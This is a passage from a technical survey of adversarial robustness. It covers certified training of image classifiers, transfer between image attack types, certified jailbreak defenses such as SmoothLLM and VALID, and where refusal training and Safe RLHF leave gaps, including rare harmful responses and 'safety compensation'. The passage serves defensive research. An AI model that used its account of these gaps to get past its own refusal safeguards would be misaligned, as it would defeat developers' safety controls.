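Mao and colleagues explain how this happens and why it lowers accuracy. In the example, when both neurons are on, raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the margin by 1 through $h_1$ and lowers it by 2 through $h_2$, for a total effect of −1. IBP adds the sizes of the two effects and gets 3. For a network of linear layers, the bound is exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that their effects don't cancel. IBP training pushes the weights toward this condition.

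The condition is very restrictive. Two linear layers with ten inputs and ten outputs have 100 combined effects of an input on an output, and only 19 of their signs can be chosen freely. A network that comes close to the condition is easy to certify, but there are many useful functions it can't represent.

Tighter bounds would restrict the weights less, but training on them usually gives worse results because their losses are harder to minimize. Mao and colleagues show that depth is also a problem, because with random starting weights the IBP interval's width grows exponentially relative to the exact interval's as layers are added. They also find that making networks wider improves certified accuracy, while making them deeper does not.

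### Training without a strict upper bound

Later methods restrict the network less by giving up the upper bound during training. SABR first uses PGD to find a damaging image, then runs IBP on a small box around that image instead of on the whole threat set. The smaller box produces narrower intervals. TAPS runs IBP through the first layers and a PGD search through the rest, so that the overestimate from one partly offsets the underestimate from the other. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial and IBP losses:

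$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the losses from the example, this average is 0.573, which is below the true worst case of 0.644. The training loss is therefore no longer an upper bound on the worst case, so a separate program, called a verifier, has to prove any guarantee after training.

Verifiers commonly use *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are on. In the example, the first neuron is always on and the second may be on or off. If the second is on, the margin is $3x_2 - x_1 - 0.2$, which is at least 0.1 for every permitted input. If the second is off, the margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.2$, which is at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the verifier has proved that every permitted input is safe, which IBP alone could not do.

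Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases the verifier must check, so researchers often stop it after 1,000 seconds per image and count unfinished images as failures. An adversarially trained network usually has too many undecided neurons for the verifier to finish. Adding some IBP loss to adversarial training reduces their number while restricting the weights less than training on IBP loss alone. This combination gives the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The guarantee depends only on the finished network, so the unsound training loss doesn't weaken it.

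Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, try to make the slow verifier unnecessary. They replace IBP's boxes with *zonotopes*, shapes that record how several neurons depend on the same input, so opposite effects can cancel. In the example, their method gives a margin between 0.1 and 0.85, which is enough for a proof without splitting into cases. Their training loss is

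$$(1-\tau)\,\ell(c) + \frac{\tau}{\epsilon}\,\|\mathcal{Y}\|$$

where $c$ is the center of the zonotope that encloses the possible outputs, $\|\mathcal{Y}\|$ measures the zonotope's size and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. The first term rewards a correct answer at the center, and the second shrinks the set of outputs in every direction, including directions that wouldn't cause an error. Koller and colleagues report competitive accuracy from networks that a verifier can check in polynomial time.

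### Results on CIFAR-10

Published comparisons of these methods used to be unreliable because researchers tuned their own methods more carefully than older ones and used different verifiers. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained the main methods on the same seven-layer network, with systematic tuning and a single verifier. With ordinary training, this network has a clean accuracy of 91.27%.

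The table gives percentages of test images. "Attacked" is accuracy under strong attacks, and "certified" is the share the verifier proved safe. EDAC is an improved form of adversarial training, CROWN-IBP uses a tighter bound for the network's final output, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR.

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
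|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | ≈0 | 78.71 | 35.93 | ≈0 |
| EDAC | 89.18 | 72.42 | ≈0 | 78.95 | 42.48 | ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.28 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.77 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 62.62 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.69 | 35.25 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 66.09 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.54 | 35.11 |
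| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

The verifier ran out of time on each of the first ten images, so the zeros for adversarial training don't mean that an attack succeeds on every image. The true worst-case accuracy of the PGD network at 8/255 could be anywhere from almost nothing to 35.93%, while that of the MTL-IBP network must be between 35.41% and 36.02%. At this radius, certified training mostly provides certainty about worst-case accuracy, since PGD training does about as well under the attacks that researchers tried.

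Getting that certainty reduces accuracy. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 24 points lower than PGD training's. At 2/255, adversarial training is better both on clean images and under attack. Using the same small network for every method also understates the loss, because adversarial training benefits from networks too deep for IBP to bound well. The deeper ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD did about ten points better under attack at 8/255 and five points better on clean images.

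On an easy task, certified training lowers clean accuracy only slightly. For MNIST digits with a pixel limit of 0.1, TAPS had 99.16% clean accuracy and 98.52% certified accuracy, while ordinary training had 99.50% clean accuracy.

The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Six certified networks all failed on 93 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits at this limit. If their failures were independent, all six would almost never fail on the same digit. Mao, Balauca and Vechev suggest that some images are intrinsically harder to certify.

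### Corrupted images

The proofs in the table don't cover changes such as blur, fog or altered brightness. Mao, Balauca and Vechev tested the networks on such changes using MNIST-C, a collection of digits with 15 kinds of corruption, none of which the networks had seen in training.

Certified training usually did better than ordinary training on corrupted digits, but the effect varied greatly with the type of corruption. It did well when only the outlines of the digits remained, while adversarial training did better on digits with added stripes. Both did poorly when the brightness changed. Where certified training did badly, adversarial training usually gave no improvement over ordinary training either. Networks with higher certified accuracy were not consistently better on corrupted digits, which fall outside the threat set that the guarantee covers.

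The researchers report similar patterns on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but they measure accuracy on corrupted images as a share of each network's clean accuracy, which favors networks that do poorly on clean images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network that lost 40% of its accuracy would still get about 55% of images right, slightly more than the MTL-IBP network trained at 8/255 gets right on clean images. The measure makes little difference on MNIST, where all the networks have similar clean accuracy.

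### How better tuning changes the ranking

Every certified method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one version of each can be misleading. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best combinations of the two, trying 300 configurations for each method and test setting, including changes to the training schedule that earlier studies had left out. The table compares some of their results with CTBench's. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

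| Method | 2/255, CTBench | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, CTBench | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

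In CTBench, MTL-IBP beat SABR in both clean and certified accuracy at 2/255. After retuning, neither is better overall. Another SABR configuration reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy by a very small margin. Retuning also raises CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by almost nine points and its certified accuracy by nearly four, so much of its apparent weakness came from poor tuning.

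At the larger radius of 8/255, the four methods differ little, and each produces some of the best combinations. The newer methods have therefore made little progress at this radius. Gowal and colleagues certified 32% of images in 2018, and the best results in both studies are only slightly above 35%.

Even these figures are somewhat too high because both studies, like many earlier ones, chose settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images, the results were worse at 2/255 for every method and almost always worse at 8/255.

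Verification is also slow. At 2/255, it took 1,585 hours for the selected SABR networks and 1,311 hours for the MTL-IBP networks. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut these totals to 227 and 208 hours without changing which configurations were best.

### Can certified training stop catastrophic overfitting?

IBP might also improve adversarial training when nobody needs a proof. PGD is slow because every training image requires several attack steps. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes only one, moving every pixel value by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. However, FGSM training can cause *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network still resists one-step attacks but its accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this happened about halfway through training. At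 24/255, the network had no resistance to multi-step attacks by the third pass through the data.

A one-step attack works best when the loss changes almost linearly across the threat set, which it doesn't in networks that collapse. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) investigated whether narrower IBP intervals would prevent the collapse. They tested MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the adversarial and IBP losses instead of averaging them. They also designed ForwAbs, a penalty that needs less computation and estimates the width of the intervals by running the network once with the absolute values of its weights.

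All three methods prevented the collapse in the FGSM experiments. The researchers then used N-FGSM, a stronger one-step method that adds random noise before the step. N-FGSM collapsed at large radii with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, and all three methods prevented this too. At a radius of 24/255, the methods also beat PGD training with five steps while taking less time. But the settings chosen for 24/255 greatly reduced robustness at 12/255, and clean accuracy fell substantially.

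Results on other data were worse. On CIFAR-100, the methods prevented the collapse but usually lowered average robustness at radii below 24/255. On SVHN, a set of house-number photos, N-FGSM alone never collapsed, but adding MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255.

Shallower networks and longer training helped. The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs, for a seven-layer network trained for 160 passes through the data. PGD-5 uses five attack steps and PGD-10 uses ten.

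| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| IBP only | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

IBP, which uses no attacks in training, beat PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 and roughly tied it at 16/255. PGD-10 was almost 11 points better at 8/255 and clearly better on CIFAR-100. De Palma and colleagues attribute the poor CIFAR-100 results to the dataset's larger number of classes. Network depth also matters, because the initial IBP loss was more than 10 billion times larger for the 18-layer network than for the shallower ones.

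IBP's advantage at large radii has little practical value so far. A classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would be right 10% of the time under any attack, and 16.73% is only modestly better. The experiments show that an upper bound can protect against stronger searches than the one used in training, as long as those searches stay inside the same threat set.

### What can be certified for language models

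Language models are much harder to bound layer by layer. Their *attention heads* combine information from different tokens, using weights that depend on the product of a "query" computed from one token and "keys" computed from the others. If an attacker can change both, the bound must cover products of two unknown quantities.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if each number in a token's internal representation can vary within its own range. Once the attacker can change the attention scores by more than a small amount, even a good approximation is intractable in general. The exact worst case is easy to compute if the query is fixed, or if the attacker can only replace tokens with others from a given list.

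Ataei also developed a bound that becomes more accurate as the perturbation shrinks. It was tighter than standard methods on every attention head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But the bound covers only one head at a time, and only small changes to that head's numerical inputs. A certificate against jailbreaks would have to cover the whole model and any rewording of the prompt.

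Defenses based on randomized smoothing avoid this problem because they need only a model's responses, so developers can apply them to closed models, as *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes.

Whereas the masking certificate from Cheng and colleagues limits the number of replaced tokens, SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how fragile the attack is. If $\alpha$ is the chance that one randomly altered copy of a prompt fails to jailbreak the model, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives the chance that a vote over $N$ copies stops the attack as

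$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If an attack has an 80% chance of failing on each altered copy of a prompt, a defense that uses ten copies stops it 99.4% of the time, but only 3.3% of the time if that chance is 20%. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attacks' success rates decline gradually as more characters change, whereas the "k-unstable" assumption requires them to drop to zero. The paper's guarantee therefore allows for a small chance that an attack still succeeds. This is more realistic, but developers have to measure that chance on known attacks, and a novel attack may survive more changes.

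Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid the problem of defining a threat set for text by allowing every possible prompt. They limit the probability of a particular response $y$, however the attacker words the request. Their method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model $G$, trained only on text about the permitted subject. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so the prompt can't manipulate it. The main model $L$ proposes a response of $n$ tokens, and the system accepts it only if

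$$L(y\mid x) \le 2^{kn}\,G(y)$$

The system makes up to $T$ attempts before declining to answer. On each attempt, it can return $y$ only if the main model proposes $y$ and $y$ passes the test, which requires the main model's probability of $y$ to be at most $2^{kn}\,G(y)$. For every prompt $x$, the system therefore returns $y$ with probability at most $T\,2^{kn}\,G(y)$.

Suppose $k = 3$ and the main model gives each token of its response a probability of 0.1. If the guide gives each token 0.05, as it might for a response on the permitted subject, the main model's probability is twice as high per token and the system accepts the response. If the guide gives each token 0.01, the ratio is ten, which is above the limit of eight, and the system rejects the response. With one attempt, no prompt can make the system return a particular 20-token response with a probability above about $10^{-22}$ if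 the guide gives each of its tokens 0.01.

This guarantee limits how probable a response can be under the worst-case prompt, but it covers only one exact response at a time. An answer with about 13 possible tokens at each of 20 positions has more than $10^{22}$ versions. Their limits add up to more than 1, which guarantees nothing about the answer as a whole. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every forbidden response, so they check the limit on a finite sample.

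The tests of VALID covered Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. A narrow subject suits the method because the guide model gives most other text a very low probability. A general-purpose assistant would need a guide model that gives ordinary chemistry answers a high probability and instructions for making a poison a very low one, even though the two can share much of their vocabulary.

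## Does training against one kind of image attack protect against others?

Training against one kind of image attack protects only partly against others, and strong training against one kind can make a classifier more vulnerable to another. Most of the results so far are for attacks that change each pixel value by a limited amount. An attacker who warps the picture or adds fog doesn't keep to that limit, so only experiments can show whether the classifier resists these attacks.

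### How image attacks differ

Most research limits the attacker by one of three distances. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and L2 is the distance that randomized smoothing uses. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used an L∞ limit of 4/255 and an L1 limit of 7.8 on CIFAR-10, and each limit allows attacks that the other forbids. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 4/255 stays within the L∞ limit, but the changes add up to 48, well over the L1 limit. The L1 limit lets an attacker move about eight values from one end of the scale to the other, which is far more than 4/255 each.

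Other attacks alter the image without directly limiting pixel changes. Some rotate the picture slightly or shift it by a few pixels. An *elastic* attack warps the image as if it were printed on rubber. Fog and snow attacks add simulated weather to the image and search for the pattern that most reduces the model's accuracy.

### Why robustness to one attack can cost robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh show the conflict in a simple task with two classes, labeled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with a fixed probability, and $d$ weak features. Each weak feature is random, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

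Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 or −0.02. One classifier uses only the strong feature, and another adds up the weak ones. The L∞ attacker can change every feature by 0.04, and the L1 attacker can make changes totaling 2.

| Classifier | No attack | L∞ attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
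| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The L∞ attacker can barely move the strong feature but can reverse the average of every weak one. The L1 attacker can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but a change of 2 hardly affects a sum that is typically about 200.

No classifier can avoid this. If the L∞ attacker lowers every weak feature of class +1 inputs by 0.04, the strong feature still usually points to +1, but the weak ones now look like class −1. If the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of class −1 inputs, the result has exactly the same distribution, so a classifier can't tell which class an input came from. Its error rates under the two attacks therefore average at least one half, which is no better than giving every input the same label.

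Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ changes and rotations. The result holds because a rotation can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. They note that their data are much simpler than real images, so the proofs don't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

### Early tests of transfer

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) looked for this conflict in real photographs. They used a 100-class subset of ImageNet and five types of attack: L∞, L2, L1, elastic and JPEG. The JPEG attack alters the frequencies that the JPEG format stores instead of the pixels. Each type came in six or seven sizes, for 32 attacks in all. They adversarially trained a separate 50-layer network against each attack and tested every network against all 32.

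Training against strong elastic attacks generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against every other type. Training against L2 attacks transferred better. It gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks than L∞ training did, but higher accuracy against all other types.

These comparisons depend on the attack sizes. A network trained on L2 can seem to resist elastic attacks if the tester tries only small warps, and fail badly on larger ones. Three months later, Kang and colleagues proposed a metric that allows for this, *Unforeseen Attack Robustness* (UAR). For an attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$,

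$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the accuracy of the network under test. ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy the researchers could get by training a reference network on that attack. A score of 100 therefore means that the network does as well as one whose developers knew the attack in advance.

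Kang and colleagues test each attack at six sizes, where size means how much the attack can change an image. They start with a size so small that a network trained on the attack loses almost no accuracy, then double it until such a network falls below 25% accuracy or the images confuse people. From these sizes they pick the six at which the trained networks' accuracies best match those for L∞, which run from 84.6% down to 12.9%. This keeps an attack from looking weak or strong just because of the sizes chosen.

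The last column of the table averages UAR over six attacks that none of these networks was trained against: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor, which overlays a striped texture. The sizes of the training attacks are on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, L∞ | UAR, L2 | Mean UAR, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞ up to 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
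| L∞ up to 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2 up to 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training protects against unseen attacks. L2 training, for example, more than tripled the mean score against them. But networks trained directly on an attack did better, scoring above 80 against it and often above 90. Stronger L∞ training raised the L∞ score but lowered the score on unseen attacks, so a developer who tested only on L∞ would have thought the network was improving.

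Random changes to the training images, which are closer to a volume objective, helped less but didn't reduce clean accuracy. AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered copies of an image, raised the mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. These networks were trained on all of ImageNet, so their clean accuracy isn't comparable with the table's.

### What later benchmarks found

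In 2023, Kang and a larger group of colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with 19 attacks. Its main score is the average accuracy under eight of them, including warping, snow, overlaid wood grain and a kaleidoscope of colored shapes. The L∞ column gives accuracy when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

| Network | Clean | L∞ attack | Eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
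| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

The best network, DINOv2, had no adversarial training. It learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images and kept its high accuracy on clean images. ConvNeXt-V2-large failed on every image under the L∞ attack but still beat both adversarially trained ResNets on unseen attacks. Better networks and more data can therefore protect against unseen attacks as well as training against the worst case does.

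Adversarial training still helps when the network stays about the same size. An ordinary ConvNeXt with 89 million weights scored 9.7% on the unseen attacks, while an L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base scored 22.3%, with clean accuracy about eight points lower. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training at 4/255 scored 37.3% alone and 45.1% when combined with PixMix, a form of data augmentation that scored 15.0% by itself. Adding PixMix to L∞ training also raised clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

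A network with a good average can still do very badly against one particular attack. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defenses against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They divided each accuracy by that of a network trained on the same attack. The best defense averaged 67.76 out of 100 over all 180 attacks. Scored by worst attack instead, the best defense got 3.30, and every defense did worse than random guessing on its worst attack.

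Elastic attacks, which move pixels around, were the hardest to resist, and no defense averaged more than 38.48 against them. Dai and colleagues also found that longer training against one threat set raised the average score on attacks outside that set but lowered the worst score, because accuracy fell against elastic attacks and rose against the others.

### Training on several attack types at once

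An obvious remedy is to put more attacks into training. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this. For each image, both run every attack in the training set. The "max" strategy trains only on the attack with the highest loss:

$$\max_{k}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(A_k(x)),\,y\big)$$

The "avg" strategy trains on the mean over all $n$ attacks:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(A_k(x)),\,y\big)$$

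Each attack $A_k$ still searches for the worst change of its own type, so averaging over attacks doesn't make the training objective a measure of how often the model fails under random noise. Both strategies need compute in proportion to the number of attacks.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy against the same types of attack used in training. "Either" counts an image as correct only if the network withstands both attacks, and "mean" averages the two accuracies. The last row combines the results of separate networks, each trained against one type of attack, to estimate what a single network could achieve if defending against one type did not conflict with defending against the other.

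| Training | L∞ and L1: either | L∞ and L1: mean | L∞ and rotation: either | L∞ and rotation: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 16.4% | 44.9% | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| The other type only | 53.1% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 41.3% |
| Avg | 59.4% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 73.0% |
| Max | 61.1% | 64.1% | 65.7% | 72.4% |
| No conflict | 66.2% | 68.6% | 71.0% | 76.8% |

Both strategies clearly beat training on one type, but they score roughly four to seven points lower than the last row. They differ from each other by less than two points on 1,000 test images, which could easily be chance.

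On MNIST, the network max-trained against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together seemed robust to attacks that follow the slope of the loss, but attacks that don't use the slope cut its accuracy to about 52%. It had learned the pixel-thresholding shortcut that Ford and colleagues described, which also flattens the loss and leaves no slope for a search to follow. The training search therefore stopped finding L1 and L2 errors that were still there.

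Networks trained against two kinds of attack were also less accurate when the attacks were combined. Tramèr and Boneh split the attacker's budget between a small rotation and a small L∞ change to the same image. The max-trained networks' accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

*S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, reports the best accuracy yet for networks that must withstand L∞, L2 and L1 attacks on CIFAR-10 images. That test doesn't include warps, rotations or weather.

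### Average or maximum on held-out types?

None of these studies compares the two strategies on held-out attack types with everything else equal. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks both ways but tested them on the types used in training, and they tried the combined attacks only on the max-trained networks.

In 2019, Kang and colleagues trained models on the worse of two attack types (max training) and tested them on types left out of training. Training on the worse of L∞ and L2 took twice the compute of training on L2 alone and gave a mean UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness) of 50.9 on the six unseen attacks, compared with 50.7. Some pairs did worse than a single type even on the attacks used in training. At the largest attack sizes tried, training on the worse of L∞ and L1 scored 44 against L∞ and 62 against L1, while training on L1 alone scored 59 and 87. They did not test training on the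 average over both attacks.

The best evidence for averaging comes from a method that picks one of the three distances at random for each training image, so its expected loss is an average over all three. It scored 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of the 2023 benchmark. Kang and colleagues compare this with 21.4% for the best network trained on one distance. But they also report 45.8% for L2 training with the same network design, so the gain may be only about five points. L2 training alone reached 51.2% when it used a much larger, computer-generated set of images.

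The same random method leads the average ranking in *MultiRobustBench*, where it hadn't trained on more than 90% of the attacks. But it scored 67.76 with extra training data and 63.54 without it, while a network trained only on L2 attacks, with a million synthetic images, scored 65.44. The method also trains on learned noise and penalizes inconsistent predictions, so its lead can't be credited to averaging. No network trained on the maximum over several distances made the top three in either the average or the worst-attack ranking, but the networks differ too much in design and data to show whether training on the maximum was the reason.

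### Certifying several distances at once

Certified training could avoid the MNIST failure, because it doesn't rely on a search. The bound has to take a different form for each distance. For a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $w_i$, the most an attacker can lower it is

$$\varepsilon_\infty \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad \varepsilon_2 \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad \varepsilon_1 \max_i |w_i|$$

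under L∞, L2 and L1 limits of $\varepsilon_\infty$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_1$. A developer can use these formulas for a network's first layer, continue with interval bounds through the others, and train on the largest of the three resulting losses or on their average.

The conflict follows from the formulas, because limiting how far an L∞ attack can lower the score favors a few important weights, while limiting an L1 attack favors many weights of similar size. In Tramèr and Boneh's task, the sum of weak features has 10,000 weights of 1, so the L∞ attacker can lower a typical score of 200 by 400, while the L1 attacker can lower it by only 2.

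A certificate for one distance also gives some guarantee for the others, but often too small a one to be useful. An L∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees safety only against L1 changes that total at most 8/255, because the attacker could put the whole total into one pixel value. The L1 attack on CIFAR-10 was 250 times larger. An L2 certificate of 0.5 gives a more useful guarantee against L∞ changes, covering those of up to 2.3/255 on the same images.

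Tramèr and Boneh suggest certifying robustness to several types of change, but they did not try it. They expect it to widen the existing gap between the robustness that developers can prove and the robustness that adversarial training achieves. For L∞ changes alone, the best networks in CTBench had certificates for about 35% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Requiring an L1 proof as well cannot raise a given network's share.

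## What does refusal training minimize, and where does that leave gaps?

Refusal training minimizes an average loss over the prompts developers collected and, in reinforcement learning, over the responses the model gives to them during training. A model can do well on this average and still, on rare occasions, give harmful responses to those prompts, or comply with harmful requests worded in ways the prompts don't include. Unlike adversarial training of image classifiers, standard refusal training doesn't start from a stated threat set, so its objective doesn't include an attacker.

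### What the training averages

The simplest form of refusal training is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers pair each harmful request $x$ with a written refusal $y$ and adjust the model to make the refusals more probable. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

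The loss on an example is 0.01 if the model assigns its refusal a probability of 99%, and 2.3 if the probability is 10%. A phrasing that isn't in the training set $D$ adds nothing to the loss, however the model responds to it.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, usually comes next. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model $R$, learns to predict which response they prefer. A reward that is higher by 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer that response. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, write the objective for the language model as

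$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term penalizes the model for moving far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this stage. The expectation averages over training prompts and the responses the model samples for each one.

Sampling makes rare failures hard to correct. If one response in 10,000 to a prompt is harmful, training that samples two responses has about a one-in-5,000 chance of including a harmful one. Angell and colleagues found many rare failures in safety-trained models. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on people's comparisons without a reward model, so it depends on which bad responses the comparisons include. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes both weaknesses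 and proposes a remedy similar to importance sampling. The method learns a proposal distribution that produces low-reward responses more often, so that training has more of them to correct.

### Safe RLHF and its average constraint

A single reward has to trade helpfulness against safety, since a complete answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores them separately. Annotators label each response safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm, then rank pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$. The safety labels and harmlessness rankings train a cost model $c$, whose score should be above zero for a harmful response and below zero for a safe one.

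The researchers first write down a strict goal, which is to maximize average helpfulness while keeping $c(x,y)\le 0$ for every training prompt and every response that the model might give. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible responses, so they replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le 0$$

$$J_R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big], \qquad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]+d$$

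A larger $d$ demands a lower average cost. To solve this, they use a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Training alternates between updating the model and updating the weight $\lambda$. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit. Once the cost is below the limit, the weight falls and training returns to improving helpfulness.

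Dai, Pan and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. From the second round on, they attacked the current model and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. The average then covered some attacks, but only the kinds they had thought to try.

### How safe answers can offset a harmful one

Peng and colleagues call the main flaw in the average constraint *safety compensation*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5.

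| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −10 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Cost, with negative values counted as 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The average cost is negative, so the model meets the constraint (with $d=0$) even though its second answer is harmful. Making the first answer even more cautious, so that its cost fell to −20, would lower the average to −7.5 and leave the harmful answer unchanged.

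The cost model gives very safe responses negative scores, so they can cancel out a harmful response's positive score in the average. This couldn't happen with a yes-or-no test for bad behavior, which scores every safe response as zero. Safe responses would still lower the average, but they couldn't bring it to zero if any response was harmful.

Peng and colleagues also found the problem in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer.

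Their alternative, *Rectified Policy Optimization* or RePO, uses the second row of the table. It replaces the average cost with the average of the positive costs alone:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c(x,y),0)\big]$$

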